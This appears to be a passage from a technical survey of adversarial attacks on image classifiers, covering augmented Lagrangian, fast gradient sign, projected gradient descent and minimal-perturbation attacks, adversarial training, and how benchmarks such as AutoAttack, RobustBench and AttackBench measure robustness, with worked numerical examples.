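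With ρ fixed at 0.08 and μ starting at 0, the first round stops at $t = 1$, where $h = 5$, so μ becomes 0.4. The second round stops at $t = 1.5$, where $h = 2.5$, and μ becomes 0.6. The third stops at $t = 1.75$, and μ becomes 0.7. Each round halves the remaining distance to the answer, so the change approaches 2 while μ approaches 0.8, the smallest $c$ that worked in the penalised attack. ρ never has to grow. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), which covers the general theory, also credits the multiplier with easing the numerical problems of a pure quadratic penalty.

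Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, found that the textbook method was too slow for this purpose because it solves one minimisation problem almost completely before each update of the multiplier. Their attack, ALMA, updates the multiplier at every step. While the network still gives the right answer, μ rises, which puts more weight on causing an error. Once the network is wrong, μ falls, and the size term matters more. They average each new value of μ with the previous ones to prevent spikes. On one MNIST digit, this averaging cut the final L2 size from 2.13 to 1.71. Every ten steps, ALMA raises ρ by a fifth if it has found no adversarial example so far and the loss has fallen by less than 5%.

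ALMA's loss would also have worked against defensive distillation. It divides the correct class's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so multiplying every logit by 100 has no effect. After the attack succeeds, the penalty keeps falling but levels off, giving it a soft floor.

On CIFAR-10, ALMA found perturbations with a median L2 size of 0.38 in 1,000 steps, averaged over three models. The Carlini–Wagner attack reached 0.40 in about 8,000 steps, which ALMA matched in 100. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, the median was 0.35 for ALMA and 0.57 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. The gap was largest on MNIST, where the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on only 3% of images for one heavily defended model, while ALMA succeeded on all of them. Giving the Carlini–Wagner attack ten times as many steps barely changed its success rate. Anyone who had tested that model with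 the Carlini–Wagner attack alone would have overestimated its robustness, as the evaluators of defensive distillation did before the same attack exposed their mistake.

ALMA's better results can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, since ALMA also differs in its loss, optimiser and step sizes. When Rony and colleagues replaced the L2 norm with LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, the Carlini–Wagner approach found smaller changes than ALMA on CIFAR-10 (0.47 against 0.60, in hundredths), but needed more than six times the computation.

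Work in general optimisation supports ALMA's cautious approach to raising ρ. *An Adaptive Augmented Lagrangian Method for Deterministic and Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) compares a rule that raises the penalty in every round with one that raises it only when progress on the condition stalls. It lists test problems that only the second rule solved, on which the first rule's final penalty was typically several orders of magnitude larger. Because the list includes only problems where the second rule did better, it illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence of how often it matters.

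Separate multipliers are more useful when an attack has several conditions to meet. A forged loan application, for example, must fool the classifier, and its debt-to-income ratio must match its debt and income. Binary search works for one weight but is impractical for a dozen at once. In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) look for the smallest L2 change that causes an error and satisfies every condition, using a multiplier and a penalty weight for each one. At regular intervals, their attack raises the penalty weights of the conditions that still fail, up to a fixed cap.

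The evaluation used an L2 budget of 0.4 and five datasets of loan, network-traffic, medical-device and water-plant data. With 300 steps, the attack succeeded on 45.2% of loan applications. MoEvA2, an evolutionary search that respects the same constraints, succeeded on 19.4%, and projected gradient descent, which ignores them, never succeeded. Given about twice the steps and a population ten times as large, MoEvA2 overtook the attack on the loan data, by 69.4% to 56.6%, and came within about a percentage point of it on the other four datasets. Each MoEvA2 step then took between 6 and 108 times as long.

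## Adversarial training against a fixed perturbation budget

In a fixed-budget attack, the attacker decides in advance how large the change may be, so there is no weight to search for. The formulation comes from research on spam and malware. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, considered an attacker who wants a malicious file to pass as a legitimate one. The classifier gives each file a score and lets it through if the score is below zero. A file scoring just below zero would pass, but the defender could stop it by moving the threshold slightly. Biggio and colleagues therefore assumed that the attacker makes the score as low as possible while staying within a distance $d_{\max}$ of the original file.

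Their algorithm was already a form of projected gradient descent. In one demonstration they attacked a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s, with a budget of 5,000 brightness levels summed over all pixels. Each of the attack's 500 steps changed the image by 10 levels, so it used the whole budget and continued even after the classifier already mistook the 3 for a 7.

Biggio and colleagues also attacked detectors of malicious PDF files that count keywords. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but can't safely remove them, so the attack could only raise the counts. Linear detectors missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. Neural networks seemed much more robust, which Biggio and colleagues traced to flat regions in the networks' scores, where the gradient is close to zero and the attack stops almost immediately. Defensive distillation later seemed robust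 for the same reason. Adding a term to the attack's objective that rewards resemblance to legitimate files gave the search a direction even where the score was flat, and the attack then evaded the networks far more often.

### The fast gradient sign method

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) set the budget in the L∞ norm, so no pixel may change by more than ε. They reasoned that digital images often store only 256 brightness levels, so a sensible classifier should ignore changes too small to store.

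A linear score $w \cdot x$ is easy to attack under this limit. Adding δ to the input changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$, which is largest when every coordinate changes by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. With $n$ coordinates and an average absolute weight of $m$, the score then changes by $\varepsilon m n$, so the same limit per pixel allows a larger change when an image has more pixels. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so with ε = 0.25 and an average absolute weight of 0.1 the score changes by 19.6.

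Goodfellow and colleagues treated a neural network as if it were linear around the input. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the training loss $L$ once and sets

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

For the two-coordinate classifier with lead $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 1$, the gradient-sign step lowers both coordinates by ε and the lead by 7ε, the most the L∞ budget allows. For a network, the step is a guess at the most damaging change, based on the slope at the starting point. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes an L2 version that divides the gradient by its Euclidean length instead of taking signs.

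The guess is often good enough to fool a network. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, the method fooled a maxout network on 89.4% of images, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

Goodfellow and colleagues took this success as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this. Many networks are made of linear pieces, and the paper found that an image and its adversarial version usually lie on different pieces, with more boundaries between pieces in the attack's direction than in a random one. This rules out the strict version of the explanation, in which the network is exactly linear between the two images. But the number of pieces doesn't measure how much the slope changes from one to the next, so the network could still be close enough to linear for a single step to work.

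The fast gradient sign method made adversarial training practical because it needs only one extra gradient per image. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the average of the loss on each image and the loss on its attacked version, making new attacked versions as the network changed. The error rate on fast gradient sign examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained with random noise of up to the same size instead, the error rate was 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise.

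The 17.9% figure describes resistance only to the attack used in training. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained the same CIFAR-10 network in three ways and attacked each version with an L∞ budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255. The table gives each version's accuracy under attack. PGD is projected gradient descent, the multi-step attack described below.

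| Training images | No attack | Fast gradient sign | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Fast gradient sign | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The network trained on fast gradient sign examples did better on those examples than on unaltered images, but it misclassified every image under a seven-step attack. Mądry and colleagues explain that the one-step attack produces a very restricted set of examples, which the network can overfit. At smaller budgets the loss is often close enough to linear that one step finds much the same examples as many steps, so the problem is less severe.

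### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and computes a new gradient at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves the result to the nearest permitted input. According to *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, 2020), Kurakin and colleagues proposed repeating the fast gradient sign method, and Mądry and colleagues then added a random starting point.

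Under the L∞ norm, the projection handles each pixel separately. A pixel that started at 0.9 with a budget of 0.3 may take any value from 0.6 to 1. If a step takes it to 1.05, the projection sets it to 1. Under the L2 norm, the projection shortens any change longer than ε to length ε and keeps its direction.

An attack on the earlier two-coordinate classifier starts from $(1, 2)$ with an L∞ budget of 1.5 and a step size of 1. The first step reaches $(0, 1)$, where the lead has dropped from 10 to 3. The second reaches $(-1, 0)$, which is 2 away from the start in each coordinate, so the projection moves the point to $(-0.5, 0.5)$. The lead there is −0.5, so the classifier makes an error. Any further step leaves the region, and the projection brings the point back to $(-0.5, 0.5)$.

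A minimal-perturbation attack has no such easy projection. The equivalent step would move an input to the nearest point that the model gets wrong, and for the original input, finding that point is the minimal-perturbation problem itself. Under a size limit, the original input and every projected point are permitted, so an attacker who stops early still has a permitted input. A minimal-perturbation attack instead requires the model to err, which it does not do on the original input, and the search may end without finding an error.

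The random start helps because, as Sriramanan and colleagues point out, the gradient at the original image may lead towards a class that the attack can't reach within the budget, even though another class is within reach. A single random start may do no better, so the benefit comes mainly from running the attack several times and keeping any successful result.

Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. They found that the end points lay about as far apart as random points in the permitted region but had nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher losses, though they accepted that isolated higher maxima might exist. Restarts still lowered accuracy. Their adversarially trained MNIST network correctly classified 93.2% of images under a 40-step attack from one start, and 90.4% when the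 attack was run from 20 starts. A slightly higher loss can be enough to cause an error when an image is near the decision boundary.

### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues combined the attack and the training into one objective:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

where θ stands for the network's parameters and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the fixed-budget attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked inputs. For each batch of images, the program attacks the current network, computes the gradient of the loss at the attacked images and updates the parameters. Then it attacks the updated network.

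The update treats the attacked images as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the parameters too. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum, because the gradient at that maximum then gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition quite holds for a neural network, so Mądry and colleagues rely on the observation that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

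"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" describes a small worst-case loss as a guarantee that no permitted attack will fool the network. That is correct for the true maximum loss, but projected gradient descent only gives a lower bound on it. The paper's results are therefore strong evidence of robustness to gradient attacks, but not a proof that every permitted attack will fail.

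Adversarial training also needs a large network. Small MNIST networks trained this way predicted the same class for every image, although they learned well when trained on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised accuracy under the 20-step attack from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%.

Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network with ε = 0.3. It classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly, and 89.3% under their strongest attack, which used 100 steps and 20 starts. When they attacked it using the Carlini–Wagner logit loss within the same budget, its accuracy was 94.0% with the loss's ordinary setting and 93.9% with a confidence margin of 50. The margin could hardly have mattered, since accuracy counts errors regardless of the network's confidence in them.

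### How far past the boundary the examples land

Seven steps of 2 brightness levels can move a pixel by 14, but the budget is 8, so most pixels stop at the budget limit. On an undefended network, this takes the image well past the decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack needed a mean change of 0.013 to reach a random target class on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, while the budget of 8 levels out of 255 is 0.031. On MNIST, the attack needed a mean change of 0.16, and the budget is 0.3. A fixed-budget attack with these settings therefore goes about twice as far as necessary, or more if it is untargeted, because it can then choose the nearest wrong class.

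Training a network against that same budget moves its decision boundary outwards, and successful examples may only just cross it. So "maximum-confidence" describes the attack's objective, while the confidence it reaches depends on the model.

Biggio and Roli conclude that minimally perturbed examples are suited to studying a model's sensitivity, and maximum-confidence attacks to assessing its security. This is convincing when the attacker is unsure what the system will do and wants a safety margin, but less so when each alteration has a drawback for the attacker. A spammer who already knows the filter exactly has no reason to change more words than necessary, and every extra change may make the message less readable.

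### Attacking the MNIST model in a different norm

Mądry and colleagues published their MNIST network as a challenge, and entrants could change each pixel by at most 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped this limit and used the elastic-net attack, which is a penalised attack with two measures of size. For a target class $q$ it solves

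$$\min_{\delta} \; c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq q} f_i(x+\delta) - f_q(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big) + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2$$

with every pixel between 0 and 1. The first term is the Carlini–Wagner loss, and with β = 0 the whole objective is their L2 attack. The L1 term makes the change sparse. After each gradient step on the other two terms, the attack shrinks every pixel's change towards zero by a fixed amount and cancels any change smaller than that. What remains is a small number of altered pixels, some of which change a great deal.

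Sharma and Chen report that such examples transferred to the MNIST model. The examples had high average L∞ distortion, but the digits looked little changed. Sharma and Chen conclude that L∞ shouldn't be the only measure of how much an image has changed.

An L∞ budget can permit changes that are large in the L1 and L2 norms and forbid changes that are small in both. A budget of 0.3 lets an attacker alter all 784 pixels by 0.3, which is an L1 size of about 235 and an L2 size of 8.4. It forbids turning ten black pixels white, although that change has an L1 size of only 10 and an L2 size of about 3.2, and a person might take it for specks of dust.

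These changes fall outside the set of perturbations the network was trained to resist. Mądry and colleagues defined that set before training, limited their main claims to it, and named better measures of visual similarity as future work. Their plots show accuracy dropping sharply soon after ε = 0.3. Training with a much larger ε would not have solved the problem, because a change of up to 0.5 per pixel is enough to turn any image uniformly grey. The classifier can give the grey image only one label, so with ten equally common classes robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. Mądry and colleagues used the same observation to discredit an earlier report of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, which had relied on the fast gradient sign method alone.

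This reply is sound for the 89.3% figure, but it doesn't cover their claim that the MNIST network also "retains significant resistance" to L2 changes, with quite good accuracy even at an L2 budget of 4.5. That budget is enough to turn 20 black pixels completely white.

The network's first layer gives a reason to doubt the L2 result. Adversarial training left only 3 of its 32 filters active, and each output a pixel's brightness if it was above some threshold and zero otherwise. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so if the threshold is above 0.3, changing a black pixel by 0.3 has no effect. Raising the pixel to 1 takes it over the threshold, but the gradient at a black pixel is zero, so a gradient attack gets no indication that a larger change would help. Mądry and colleagues measured L2 resistance with projected gradient descent, which probably made the network look more robust than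 it was. An adversarial example transferred from another network doesn't depend on these gradients.

The filters are only part of the defence. When Mądry and colleagues built similar features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, projected gradient descent made it misclassify every test image.

### What a defender can claim from one budget and one norm

An attack at one budget gives an upper limit on robust accuracy at that budget. In this case, at most 89.3% of the MNIST test images are safe from every L∞ change of up to 0.3. True robust accuracy is the same or higher at smaller budgets, but the measurement supports no claim of robustness at larger budgets.

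A claim in one norm implies something about the others, because a change's L∞ size is never larger than its L2 size, which is never larger than its L1 size. An image that is safe from all L∞ changes up to 0.3 is therefore also safe from all L2 and L1 changes up to 0.3. This is of little use because 0.3 is a small L2 bound. Carlini and Wagner's attack already needed a mean L2 change of 1.76 on an ordinary MNIST network.

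Increasing resistance in one norm can reduce it in another. Biggio and Roli describe training against bounded changes as creating a margin specific to one kind of noise. For a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary is the lead divided by a norm of the weights, and that norm depends on how the change is measured: it is the sum of the absolute weights for L∞, their Euclidean length for L2 and the largest absolute weight for L1. Suppose a second classifier has the lead $5x_2$, which is 10 at $(1, 2)$, the same as for the first.

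| Lead | L∞ distance | L2 distance | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 1$ | 1.43 | 2 | 2.5 |
| $5x_2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A defender who tests only with L∞ changes would choose the second classifier without noticing that it protects somewhat less against L1 changes. The L2 test does not distinguish the two classifiers.

The perturbation budgets from 2017 are still in use, though the models have changed. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, trains with L∞ limits of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Keeping these limits makes new defences easy to compare with old ones, but a better score at either setting applies only to that norm and budget.

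## Measuring a defence at one budget or along the whole curve

Most robustness scores for image classifiers come from tests at a single agreed budget. The usual tool is AutoAttack, and a public leaderboard, RobustBench, ranks models by the results. Other researchers prefer to estimate the smallest change that makes the model misclassify each image, then plot the whole robustness curve. Exact attacks of either kind would give the same results at every budget, so the dispute is about how well real solvers work and which number best describes a defence.

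### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence and counts an image as robust only if all four fail to make the model misclassify it. Two are versions of APGD, a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. One maximises cross-entropy, and the other uses the difference-of-logits ratio, the same scale-independent loss as the augmented Lagrangian attack ALMA. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square, searches at random without gradients.

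Square is a weak attack on its own. When Liang and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 model with an L2 budget of 0.5, the model kept 87.9% accuracy under Square and 80.9% under APGD with two losses. But Square is worth including because it can find errors when a defence masks its gradients.

AutoAttack requires no tuning, but the number of passes it makes through the network varies by model. Under L∞, Scionis and colleagues measured between 183 and 6,691 passes per image. The model that needed the fewest had a robust accuracy of zero and the one that needed the most had 67.8%, presumably because AutoAttack stops attacking an image once one of its component attacks succeeds.

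RobustBench uses one budget per norm, which on CIFAR-10 is 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L∞. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 30 defended models, many of them from RobustBench, using 1,000 images for each. The best CIFAR-10 scores were 77.1% under L2 and 67.8% under L∞, and the best ImageNet score was 53.9% at an L∞ budget of 4/255. These scores don't show leaderboard positions, because they cover only a selection of models and a subset of images.

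### Approximating the boundary by a flat surface

FAB and an older attack called DeepFool both treat the decision boundary as flat near the current point. If $f_y$ is the right class's logit and $f_i$ a rival's, the estimated distance to the boundary between them is

$$\frac{|f_i(x) - f_y(x)|}{\|\nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f_y(x)\|_q}$$

where $q$ is 2 for L2 changes, 1 for L∞ changes and ∞ for L1 changes. The attack picks the rival with the shortest estimated distance and moves to the flat approximation of that boundary. For the linear classifier used earlier, the estimate is exact and a single step finds the smallest change.

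A curved boundary is harder. Suppose the right class's lead is

$$g(x) = 4 - 2x_1 - x_1x_2$$

and the input is $(0, 0)$. The nearest error is at about $(1.45, 0.76)$, a distance of 1.64. At the input, $g$ is 4 and its gradient is $(-2, 0)$, so the flat approximation is the line $x_1 = 2$. DeepFool moves to $(2, 0)$, where $g = 0$, and stops there with a change of length 2. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, explain that DeepFool tries to reach the boundary quickly but has no incentive to stay near the original input.

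FAB, which they introduce in that paper, continues from there. It moves the point a tenth of the way back towards the input, to $(1.8, 0)$, and computes a new flat approximation of the boundary, the line $2x_1 + 1.8x_2 = 4$. It then takes a weighted average of two points on this line, the one closest to the current point, $(1.91, 0.10)$, and the one closest to the original input, $(1.10, 0.99)$. The second point's weight is the current point's distance from the line divided by the sum of the current point's and the input's distances from it, up to a cap. Here the weight is 1/11. The result, $(1.84, 0.18)$, is an error at a distance of 1.85 from the input. Another round reduces the distance to 1.76, and further rounds bring it closer to 1.64.

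This leaves out a small deliberate overshoot that helps FAB cross the boundary. A final search along the line back to the original input removes most of the excess. FAB can also restart from random points whose distance from the original input is half the length of the best change found so far.

Croce and Hein found that, on an adversarially trained MNIST network, averaging in the projection of the original input improved on DeepFool even without the backward step. They also proved that multiplying all the logits by a positive constant doesn't change FAB's output, so the inflated logits of a distilled network would not have stopped it.

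### Moving the budget during the search

DDN and FMN find small changes by taking the same kind of steps as a fixed-budget attack, but they adjust the budget as they go. DDN, short for decoupled direction and norm, uses the gradient of the loss to choose the direction of the change and sets its length separately. The length is a budget that shrinks when the model misclassifies the current point and grows when it doesn't. DDN always rescales the change to exactly that length, and it works only for L2.

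*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* extends the idea to L0, L1 and L∞. Its attack, FMN, repeats two operations. It first sets the budget ε:

- If the attack hasn't yet found an error, ε is the length of the current change plus the estimated distance to the boundary.
- If the current point is an error, ε shrinks by a small percentage, and never exceeds the length of the best change found.
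- If the current point is correct but the attack found an error earlier, ε grows by a small percentage.

It then takes a gradient step that lowers $g$ and projects the result back inside the budget. Under the L0 norm, the projection keeps the ε largest changes and sets the rest to zero.

The table shows FMN running on the curved example, with a fixed step length of 1 and fixed budget adjustments of 10%. The real attack decreases both as it runs.

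| Step | Budget ε | Point after the step | $g$ | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | (1.00, 0.00) | 2.00 | no |
| 2 | 1.89 | (1.84, 0.44) | −0.49 | yes |
| 3 | 1.70 | (1.59, 0.62) | −0.16 | yes |
| 4 | 1.53 | (1.39, 0.65) | 0.32 | no |
| 5 | 1.69 | (1.52, 0.74) | −0.16 | yes |

The budget now oscillates around 1.64, and smaller adjustments would bring it closer. In the first step, FMN's change has length 1 although the budget is 2, whereas DDN would have stretched it to the full budget. This stretching is a particular problem in sparse norms, where it hinders the search for a better direction. FMN also uses the logit difference where DDN uses cross-entropy, and it estimates its own starting budget.

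### One run, every budget

Suppose a minimal-perturbation attack on defence A returns these L∞ distances for five images, in brightness levels out of 255: 2, 4, 9, 10 and 11. Three of the five distances are larger than 8, so robust accuracy at a budget of 8 is 60%. The same five numbers give the accuracy at any other budget. For defence B, the distances are 5, 6, 7, 20 and 30.

| Budget | 0 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 15 |
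|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 100% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Defence B | 100% | 100% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

A fixed-budget test at 8 would rank A first, but B does better at every other non-zero budget in the table. A tester using a fixed-budget attack would have to run it again at each budget to discover this.

The area under the curve, taken to the point where it reaches zero, is the mean distance, which is 7.2 for A and 13.6 for B. The mean favours B largely because of its last two images. The median is 9 for A and 7 for B, so the choice of summary can reverse the ranking, as the choice of budget can, and only the full list of distances avoids this.

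### What the solver, loss and norm change

By default, AutoAttack stops APGD and FAB after 100 steps per run, which is usually too early. Liang and colleagues gave both solvers 500 steps on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 on 85 images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The number of steps each solver took to find its best solution varied widely between images, and even these higher limits may not have been enough.

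PWCF is a general-purpose solver for constrained problems. It stops when its solution meets the constraints closely enough and seems to be near a point where no small move would improve it. If it reaches its step limit first, the user can see how far the solution is from meeting these conditions. The table gives the median size of the smallest changes that FAB and PWCF found.

| Images and norm | FAB | PWCF |
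|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L1 | 10.50 | 7.29 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.0245 | 0.0252 |
| ImageNet subset, L1 | 400.6 | 390.6 |
| ImageNet subset, L2 | 6.81 | 6.88 |
| ImageNet subset, L∞ | 0.028 | 0.029 |

The only large difference is on CIFAR-10 under L1, where FAB's median is 44% higher than PWCF's. A robustness curve based on FAB alone would have greatly overstated robustness there. PWCF was usually faster than FAB, but about ten times slower than APGD on the fixed-budget problem.

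The loss can matter more than the solver. Under L∞, one CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 88.7% when PWCF maximised cross-entropy and 68.2% when it maximised the wrong class's lead over the correct class. The gradient of cross-entropy grows as the attack succeeds, and Liang and colleagues think the loss then outweighs the size limit, which makes the limit hard for PWCF to satisfy. APGD was much less sensitive to the loss, with robust accuracies of 69.4% for cross-entropy and 67.7% for the lead.

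Attacks can also differ in how widely they spread a perturbation across the input's coordinates. *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*, by Liang, Liang and colleagues, measures this spread by dividing the perturbation's L1 size by its L2 size. The result is 1 if the attack alters a single coordinate and 10 if it alters 100 coordinates equally. On 500 ImageNet images, L1 attacks gave the sparsest perturbations and L∞ attacks the densest, as expected. But changing the loss while keeping the same norm and solver also affected the spread, especially with PWCF, whose perturbations varied more in sparsity than those from APGD or FAB.

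A fixed budget allows this variety because, if it exceeds the distance to the nearest error, a whole region of permitted inputs may be misclassified, and an attack that only counts errors can return any of them. There can also be several smallest changes, but they all have the same length. Liang and colleagues conclude that the distance to the nearest error is a more reliable measure than robust accuracy, and that testers need many solvers to cover the possible patterns.

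Their conclusion doesn't follow from the variety alone. Robust accuracy counts an image as broken whichever error the attack finds, so having many errors to find should make the test easier to get right. Variety among solvers matters when some of them find no error at all. This effect seems small in the paper's measurements, where adding PWCF's results to those of APGD with both losses lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. Distances have the same weakness, as the L1 results for FAB show.

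The variety has clearer implications for adversarial training, where the network learns from whichever examples the attack produces. Liang and colleagues suggest that this is why robustness in one norm often fails to carry over to another. One of their tests is less convincing. They report that two networks, one trained with L2 attacks and the other with a perceptual measure of size, both had zero robust accuracy at an L1 budget of 1,200. But FAB had needed a mean L1 change of only 435 on the perceptually trained network, so a budget of 1,200 would be expected to break almost every image.

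### Giving every attack the same number of queries

Giving attacks the same number of steps doesn't make a comparison fair, because some attacks need more computation per step. Each FMN step needs one forward pass through the network and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Each FAB step needs two forward passes and one backward pass. If each pass counts as one query, a limit of 1,000 queries allows FMN 500 steps and FAB about 333. Carlini and Wagner compared losses using 20 rounds of 10,000 steps, which takes at least 400,000 queries per image.

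AttackBench, the benchmark of Cinà and colleagues, counts queries by wrapping the network in a program that records every pass. Once an attack reaches its query limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a zero gradient, so the attack can finish without crashing but can't improve. AttackBench then takes the best adversarial example found before the limit.

Its optimality score compares the area under an attack's robustness curve with the area under the best known curve. Let $\rho_0$ be the model's accuracy on unaltered images and $\varepsilon_0$ the budget at which the best known curve reaches zero. If $A$ is the area under the attack's curve up to $\varepsilon_0$ and $A^*$ the area under the best known curve, the score is

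$$\frac{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

An attack that always matches the smallest known change scores 1. One that finds no errors within $\varepsilon_0$ scores 0.

Suppose defence A's five distances are the smallest known, and a weaker attack finds 2, 5, 9, 12 and 11. The curve stops at $\varepsilon_0 = 11$, so the 12 counts as 11 and the area is 7.6. The score is $(11 - 7.6)/(11 - 7.2)$, or 89%. If the fifth image had a distance of 30, and both attacks found it, the score would be 97%, even though the weaker attack's distances for the other four images were the same. A few very robust images can therefore push every attack's score towards 100%, so a difference of one percentage point can matter.

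For AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, in more than 800 configurations, on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. Only a few implementations outperformed the rest, and the tests uncovered five programming errors in some of the attacks. They ran each implementation with its existing settings, so a low score may reflect poor defaults rather than a poor method. The FMN paper instead tuned each attack, running it 10 to 16 times per image in one comparison. Tuning is better for judging an algorithm, but a tester who runs a library as installed will get results closer to AttackBench's.

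### Thirty defences along the curve

Scionis and colleagues used this score to assemble collections of minimal-perturbation attacks. They took 20 defended CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models, chose the attacks using 17 of these 30 models, and tested the collections on the other 13.

The pool of solvers includes DDN, FMN, an augmented Lagrangian attack and a new version of APGD. The new version keeps APGD's gradient steps but adjusts the budget during the search, much as FMN does, which turns a leading fixed-budget attack into a minimal-perturbation attack. Most solvers can restart from random points, and all can target particular wrong classes. An algorithm builds each collection by repeatedly adding whichever run, or extension of a run, gives the largest gain in optimality per extra query. It produced collections of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries for each norm, none of which uses DDN.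 The largest L∞ collection uses 7,500 queries for the new APGD, 1,000 for FMN and the rest for another solver.

The table compares AutoAttack with the 12,000-query collections on the 13 held-out models. AutoAttack's curve joins its results at ten budgets with straight lines.

| Norm | Mean optimality, AutoAttack | Mean optimality, collection | Models on which the collection matched or beat AutoAttack |
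|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 |
| L2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 |
| L∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 |

The comparison favours the collections in two ways. The best known curve comes from the same pool of attacks as the collections, so the whole pool would score 100% by definition. AutoAttack isn't in the pool, so it gets no credit for finding a smaller change than the pool did. The straight lines can also distort AutoAttack's curve. Suppose robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 80% at one budget and 40% at another. If the true value halfway between them is 50%, the straight line gives 60% and makes the attack look weaker than it is. Where the curve bends the other way, the line makes AutoAttack look stronger. The L∞ difference is small enough for such errors to matter.

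Seven of the 13 held-out models come from papers that also supplied a model for choosing the attacks, so they may share weaknesses with the models used to choose them.

At RobustBench's own budgets, the 12,000-query collections found a robust accuracy at least as low as AutoAttack's on all 13 models under L2. For one ImageNet model at an L2 budget of 3, AutoAttack left a robust accuracy of 20.3%, and the collection reduced it to 15.5%. Under L∞, the collections matched or beat AutoAttack on only five models. AutoAttack's L∞ figures were 0.2 percentage points lower on average, and it used fewer queries. Scionis and colleagues point out that they built the collections to approximate the whole curve, not to do well at one budget.

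The ranking of models depends on the budget. Scionis and colleagues ranked models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at ten budgets. Over that range, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under L2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under L∞. Some of this movement is expected, because the order at very small budgets is close to that of ordinary accuracy. But one pair also switched order above the standard budget. At the standard L2 budget of 0.5, a model trained only on L∞ attacks had a robust accuracy of 71.1%, compared with 58.9% for a model trained on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together, but the second model was ahead at larger budgets.

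Scionis and colleagues also propose a ranking that doesn't require choosing a budget. For each image, they take the largest distance that any of the models achieves, and these distances give the curve of a hypothetical best defence. They then divide the area under each model's curve by the area under that one. Under L∞ on CIFAR-10, the model that ranked first by this measure was third under AutoAttack at 8/255, 1.3 percentage points behind two models tied for first.

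Using the area is still a choice about budgets, because it gives them all equal weight. For defences A and B, the imaginary best defence has distances 5, 6, 9, 20 and 30, with a mean of 14, so A scores 51% and B scores 97%. Someone who only cares about changes of up to 8 levels would still prefer A, at least at exactly 8. Scionis and colleagues accept that the area hides where on the curve a defence is strong. A score also depends on which other models are in the comparison, so they have published a fixed set of reference models.

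Their collections are also limited to attacks that follow gradients, so a defence that masks its gradients may look robust at every budget. Without a gradient-free attack such as Square, the collections may miss the kind of masking that made defensive distillation seem to work.

### When one budget is enough

A single budget suits a claim that specifies one. If a defender trains a network to resist L∞ changes of up to 8/255, the evaluation needs to measure how often the network fails within that limit. A fixed-budget attack can use all its computation for this, and it can stop as soon as it finds a change that causes an error, without looking for a smaller one.

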